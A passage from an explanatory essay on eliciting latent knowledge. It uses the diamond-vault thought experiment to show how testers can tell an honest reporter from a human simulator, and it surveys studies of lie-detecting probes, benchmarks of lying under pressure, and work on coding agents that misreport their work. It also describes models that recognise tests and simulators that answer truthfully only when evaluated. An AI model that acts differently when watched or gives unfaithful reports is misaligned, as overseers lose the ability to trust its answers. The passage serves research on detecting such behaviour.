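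An experiment with images is harder to explain in this way. Burns and colleagues had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, label pictures for two newer models that had learned from images without labels or text. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. The stronger model reached 64.2% after learning from AlexNet's labels, and 74.9% after learning from correct ones. Since it had learned without text, it couldn't have improved on AlexNet by imitating what a better-informed person would say. Its own way of grouping images must have helped it correct the labels. This is the best evidence in these experiments that a model can use a flawed judge to find a concept it has formed for itself. But people easily recognize the categories used, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same would happen with a fact that a model has discovered and no person could label.

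## Checking whether a trained system reports or simulates

A developer can't tell from a reporter's training score whether it is a direct translator or a human simulator. But a direct translator's answer depends on what happened, while a human simulator's depends on what a person would conclude, and a tester can change either without changing the other.

### Changing the fact and the view separately

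If the diamond is in the vault in two cases, but the camera shows the diamond in one and a photo of an empty pedestal in the other, only the human simulator's answer should change. In a second test, the camera shows a diamond in both cases, but in one of them what it shows is a photo and a thief has taken the real diamond. A person would see no difference, so only the direct translator's answer should change, provided the predictor has understood the theft.

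The table gives the answers to "Is the diamond in the vault?"

| Where the diamond is | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the vault | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| In the vault | A photo of an empty pedestal | Yes | No |
| Stolen | A photo of the diamond | No | Yes |
| Stolen | The empty pedestal | No | No |

Ordinary training data contains only cases from the top and bottom rows, where the reporters agree. A test needs cases from both middle rows, because a reporter that answered "no" to everything would look perfectly honest if the tester used only thefts hidden behind a photo.

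The rule "answer yes if there is a diamond on screen" gives the same four answers as the human simulator. To distinguish them, the tester can add cases in which people would distrust the picture, for example because the list of actions plainly includes switching the camera to a recording. The human simulator would then answer "no", while the rule would still answer "yes". The vault's owner may not care which one they have, because neither would report a well-hidden theft.

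### Collecting the cases

The tester needs cases that mislead evaluators but where someone knows the truth by other means, such as a staged theft where the person who staged it knows where the diamond went. Christiano and colleagues also mention testing methods with weaker training data and "held out overseers". In the vault, the people labeling the training data might see one camera, while the overseers checking the test answers see four.

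The tester also has to measure what evaluators believe, by showing several people the same footage and actions and keeping the cases where they confidently agree on the wrong answer. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a task that partly fits. Five people judged which of two blog posts a man had written. Their labels were consistent, but only 60% were correct on the 100 test examples. The other 40 examples have known answers that people got wrong, though a tester would also want to know how confident the people were.

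Developers have to keep these cases out of the training data and shouldn't use them to choose between reporters. If a developer tries 50 reporters and keeps the one that does best on the test, that reporter's score will partly reflect luck. The developer then needs a fresh set of cases to find out how good the reporter is.

### An example with 200 cases

Suppose a tester asks three systems whether the diamond is in the vault. The test has 200 cases in which evaluators are confidently wrong, 50 of each of four kinds. All three systems have done well on ordinary cases, so none is simply bad at answering the question. This table of made-up numbers shows how many true answers each system gives.

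| Kind of case (50 each) | Truth | Evaluators' answer | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the diamond over the lens | Gone | There | 47 | 3 | 48 |
| Photo of an empty pedestal over the lens | There | Gone | 46 | 2 | 47 |
| Glass copy on the pedestal | Gone | There | 45 | 4 | 9 |
| Thief takes a glass copy, real diamond hidden in the vault | There | Gone | 46 | 3 | 6 |
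| **True answers out of 200** | | | **184** | **12** | **110** |

Since each question has only two possible answers and the evaluators are always wrong, every false answer matches theirs.

System A gives the true answer 92% of the time, while a simulator of these evaluators would never do so. This is strong evidence that A isn't simulating them. With 200 cases, its accuracy on these kinds of tampering is probably between 87% and 95%. The result doesn't show how A would do with other kinds.

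System B repeats the evaluators' error 188 times. A human simulator would do this, but so would a direct translator if the thieves had also fooled its predictor.

System C is right in 95 of the 100 cases with photos but only 15 of the 100 with glass copies, so it isn't guessing. Its total of 110 wouldn't show this, because someone who flipped a coin 200 times would usually get between 86 and 114 right. C may translate what the predictor represents about the camera but rely on human judgment about the stone. It may instead simulate a person who knows that photos can be put over lenses but has never thought about glass copies. Or the predictor may be unable to tell glass from diamond.

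The owner needs the separate rows to decide how far to trust C. If the SmartVault searched for plans that C approved, C would reject plans that rely on a photo, but the SmartVault could still choose a plan that ends with a glass copy on the pedestal.

### Ignorance or simulation

The tester can check whether C's errors come from missing information by seeing whether the predictor uses that information for something else. For example, breath fog clears almost at once from diamond, which conducts heat well, but lingers on glass. The tester gives the predictor the same situation, adds a puff of moist air to the plan, and has it predict the footage. If the predicted fog lingers on the copies but not on real diamonds, the predictor can distinguish them.

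Suppose the forecast is right in 95 of the 100 cases with glass copies. C gave a false answer in 85 of the 100, so the predictor must have told the stones apart in at least 80 of the cases C got wrong. The predictor's ignorance would then be a poor explanation for C's errors. If the forecasts were no better than chance, a direct translator would have made similar errors, and the developer should improve the predictor before attributing the errors to the reporter.

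The puff of air complicates the test because it gives the predictor a reason to work out what the stone is made of, which it may not have had in the original plan. For this reason, one of Christiano and colleagues' signs that a model knows a fact is that the fact helps it on the particular input in question. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) likewise stresses the need to track whether a model's beliefs persist from one context to another. The tester could look for internal features that distinguish glass from diamond when there is fog, then check whether the same features are active when there is none.

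Language models have no separate forecast to inspect, so researchers need other evidence of what a model believes. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept any one of three kinds:

- The text the model has read contains clear evidence for the statement, such as the output of a tool.
- The model denies the statement under some pressure or incentive, but asserts it when researchers remove the pressure and change as little else as possible.
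- The model did well on training data that it could have learned only by taking the statement to be true.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) puts a model under pressure to lie, then asks about the same fact three times without pressure. If the model's answer under pressure contradicts its unpressured answer, it has lied, and if it gives the same false answer throughout, it is probably mistaken.

This works for lies but could misclassify a human simulator. A simulator answers falsely because a person would be wrong, with or without pressure, so it would give the same false answer all three times and look honestly mistaken. To expose it, a tester would need evidence of what the model knows that doesn't come from asking it, such as what it has read or learned in training.

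### Tests that cover part of the design

Some evaluations from 2026 vary the truth separately from what somebody thinks or can see. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used math problems with one correct and one incorrect solution, and a prompt indicating that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. They then tried several methods of getting the right answer from a language model. Some methods used no correct labels, and others used labels only for an easier task.

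Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when the character's opinion was present. Equally irrelevant changes in style had less effect. Adding extra punctuation to a random solution usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and changing the tense usually changed it by less than two. But the prompt stated the character's opinion, whereas a human simulator would have to infer the human's.

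In another test, the researchers used statements whose accuracy was unrelated to their political slant. When the prompt asked which statements were accurate, nearly every method sorted them more by political slant than by accuracy. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed in real use, because these methods are most useful when nobody has correct labels to check the results against.

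Hollinsworth and colleagues did the opposite, keeping the visible evidence the same while changing the fact. Two models each denied having a particular hidden goal, but one was lying. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure. A probe trained on the models' internal activations still flagged 94% of the lies and only 3% of the honest denials.

A probe that had learned to predict what a reader would conclude could not have detected the model's goal, because the output gave a reader no sign of it. This result is some of the clearest evidence so far that a detector can track a fact that isn't visible in the output. However, a model's own goal may be easier to detect than a fact about a diamond, and training a model to have a goal might also leave other traces that the probe could detect.

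Another check compares a reporter with an outsider who sees the same evidence but not the model's internal state. If the reporter does no better than the outsider on misleading cases, it may not be using the internal state. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* includes such a comparison. The researchers added a separate "observer" role to a language model and trained the observer to answer questions about what the model's usual assistant role does. They tested it on behavior such as lying under pressure and giving in to a user's opinion.

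The observer averaged 0.907, where guessing would score 0.5. The assistant itself scored 0.776 on the same questions. Two larger outside models, trained on the same examples as the observer, scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests the observer used information that isn't in the transcript. But a more capable outside model without this training scored 0.828, so the two trained models may have been a weak comparison, and the advantage of seeing the internal state may be smaller than it looks.

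### What a good result leaves open

A system that gives the true answer in all 200 cases may still be simulating someone better informed than the evaluators in the test. Somebody must know the truth about every test case to score the answers, and a simulator of that person would also get all 200 right. A test with cases that fool better-informed evaluators would have the same limit.

A system may also detect that a case is a test. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* reports some evidence of this for Google's Gemini. Given one MASK prompt, Gemini readily dropped its role when asked and judged the prompt unrealistic.

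This problem makes simulators especially hard to detect. Friedl and colleagues' evaluation simulator imitates whoever evaluates its answers, and in a staged case that is the tester, who knows where the diamond is. A simulator that recognizes the staging can therefore give the true answer without changing how it works, then go back to repeating the owner's mistakes after the test.

The tester can make test cases harder to recognize by building them from real footage and mixing them with ordinary ones. The tester can also change only what the reporter is told about its evaluator. A direct translator's answer shouldn't depend on who will grade it. If a reporter changes its answer about the diamond when the prompt mentions a careless evaluator instead of an expert, it is taking the evaluator into account, as the successful models in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* did.

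### Heeding the one reporter that objects

An owner may have to decide whether to run a plan before anybody can certify a reporter. In that case, Christiano and colleagues advise training many different reporters and distrusting any plan for which even one reports tampering.

The reporters should differ in ways that might give them different blind spots. Besides the penalties, Christiano and colleagues would vary the network designs, the training algorithms and the data. Some labels would come from different people, who might make different mistakes, and a small number would come from extremely careful work. Some reporters would train on cautious data with few errors, and others on the hardest cases available. Where possible, the researchers would keep some of this data from the predictor, so that it couldn't determine with certainty how capable the evaluators were.

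Developers can experiment with new penalties more safely if they train many reporters, because a bad penalty then spoils only one of them and the owner needs just one reporter to reveal each problem. With a single reporter, a new penalty might accidentally favor the human simulator and make the vault less safe.

A human simulator gives the same reassurance whether or not there is hidden tampering, so an alarm is much stronger evidence than a reassurance. This is why one reporter that raises an alarm can overrule nine that give reassurance.

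Suppose, for example, that 1% of plans with good footage involve hidden tampering, and the owner has ten reporters. If there is tampering, each reporter has a 10% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If there isn't, each has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm. When nine reporters report no tampering and one reports tampering, the probability of tampering rises from 1% to about 28%. When all ten report no tampering, it falls only to about 0.35%. A majority vote would approve the plan in both cases.

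If ten such reporters erred independently, all ten would miss the tampering 35% of the time, so their silence is weak evidence that no tampering occurred. If they shared a blind spot, all ten would miss it more often, and a search that kept trying plans until no reporter objected would tend to find plans that fall in that blind spot.

The argument fails if training rewards reporters for alarming answers or for disagreement, because they might then report tampering on sound plans. Developers should instead make the reporters differ by varying the data and the penalties.

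Canavan and colleagues found that combining many probes helped only partly against misleading features. This doesn't directly test the advice, though, because some of their combinations weighted each probe positively or negatively according to whether it agreed with the group, which favors the majority over a single probe that disagrees.

### The price of false alarms

Even honest reporters sometimes raise false alarms, and an owner who acts on every alarm will act on those too. The table repeats the ten-reporter example with a higher rate of false alarms.

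| Chance that a reporter flags a sound plan | Probability of tampering after one alarm and nine reassurances | Sound plans that at least one reporter flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 28% | 1% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% |

At the higher rate, a single alarm hardly changes the probability of tampering, and the owner has to reject or investigate almost one sound plan in five.

A false-alarm rate of 2% is realistic for a good detector. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined 435 reports in which AI agents described their programming work, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them. Its detector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Together with its other scores, these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 2% of the faithful claims. That caused few problems because roughly one claim in five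 was unfaithful. If only one in 1,000 had been, the same error rates would have produced about 26 false alarms for every unfaithful claim it caught.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what the owner can do after it. If there are plenty of other good plans, rejecting a sound one does little harm. If a thief is already at the door and every plan sets off an alarm from at least one reporter, the owner must override an alarm. Measuring each reporter's false alarms beforehand, on plans that people fully understand, helps the owner decide which one. A single alarm from a reporter that rarely raises false ones deserves more weight than several from a reporter that raises them constantly.

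Christiano and colleagues thought this combination of methods could plausibly work when the difficulty is translating between the predictor's concepts and human ones. They thought that, without further research, it would almost certainly fail for large models that do their own search or learning internally.
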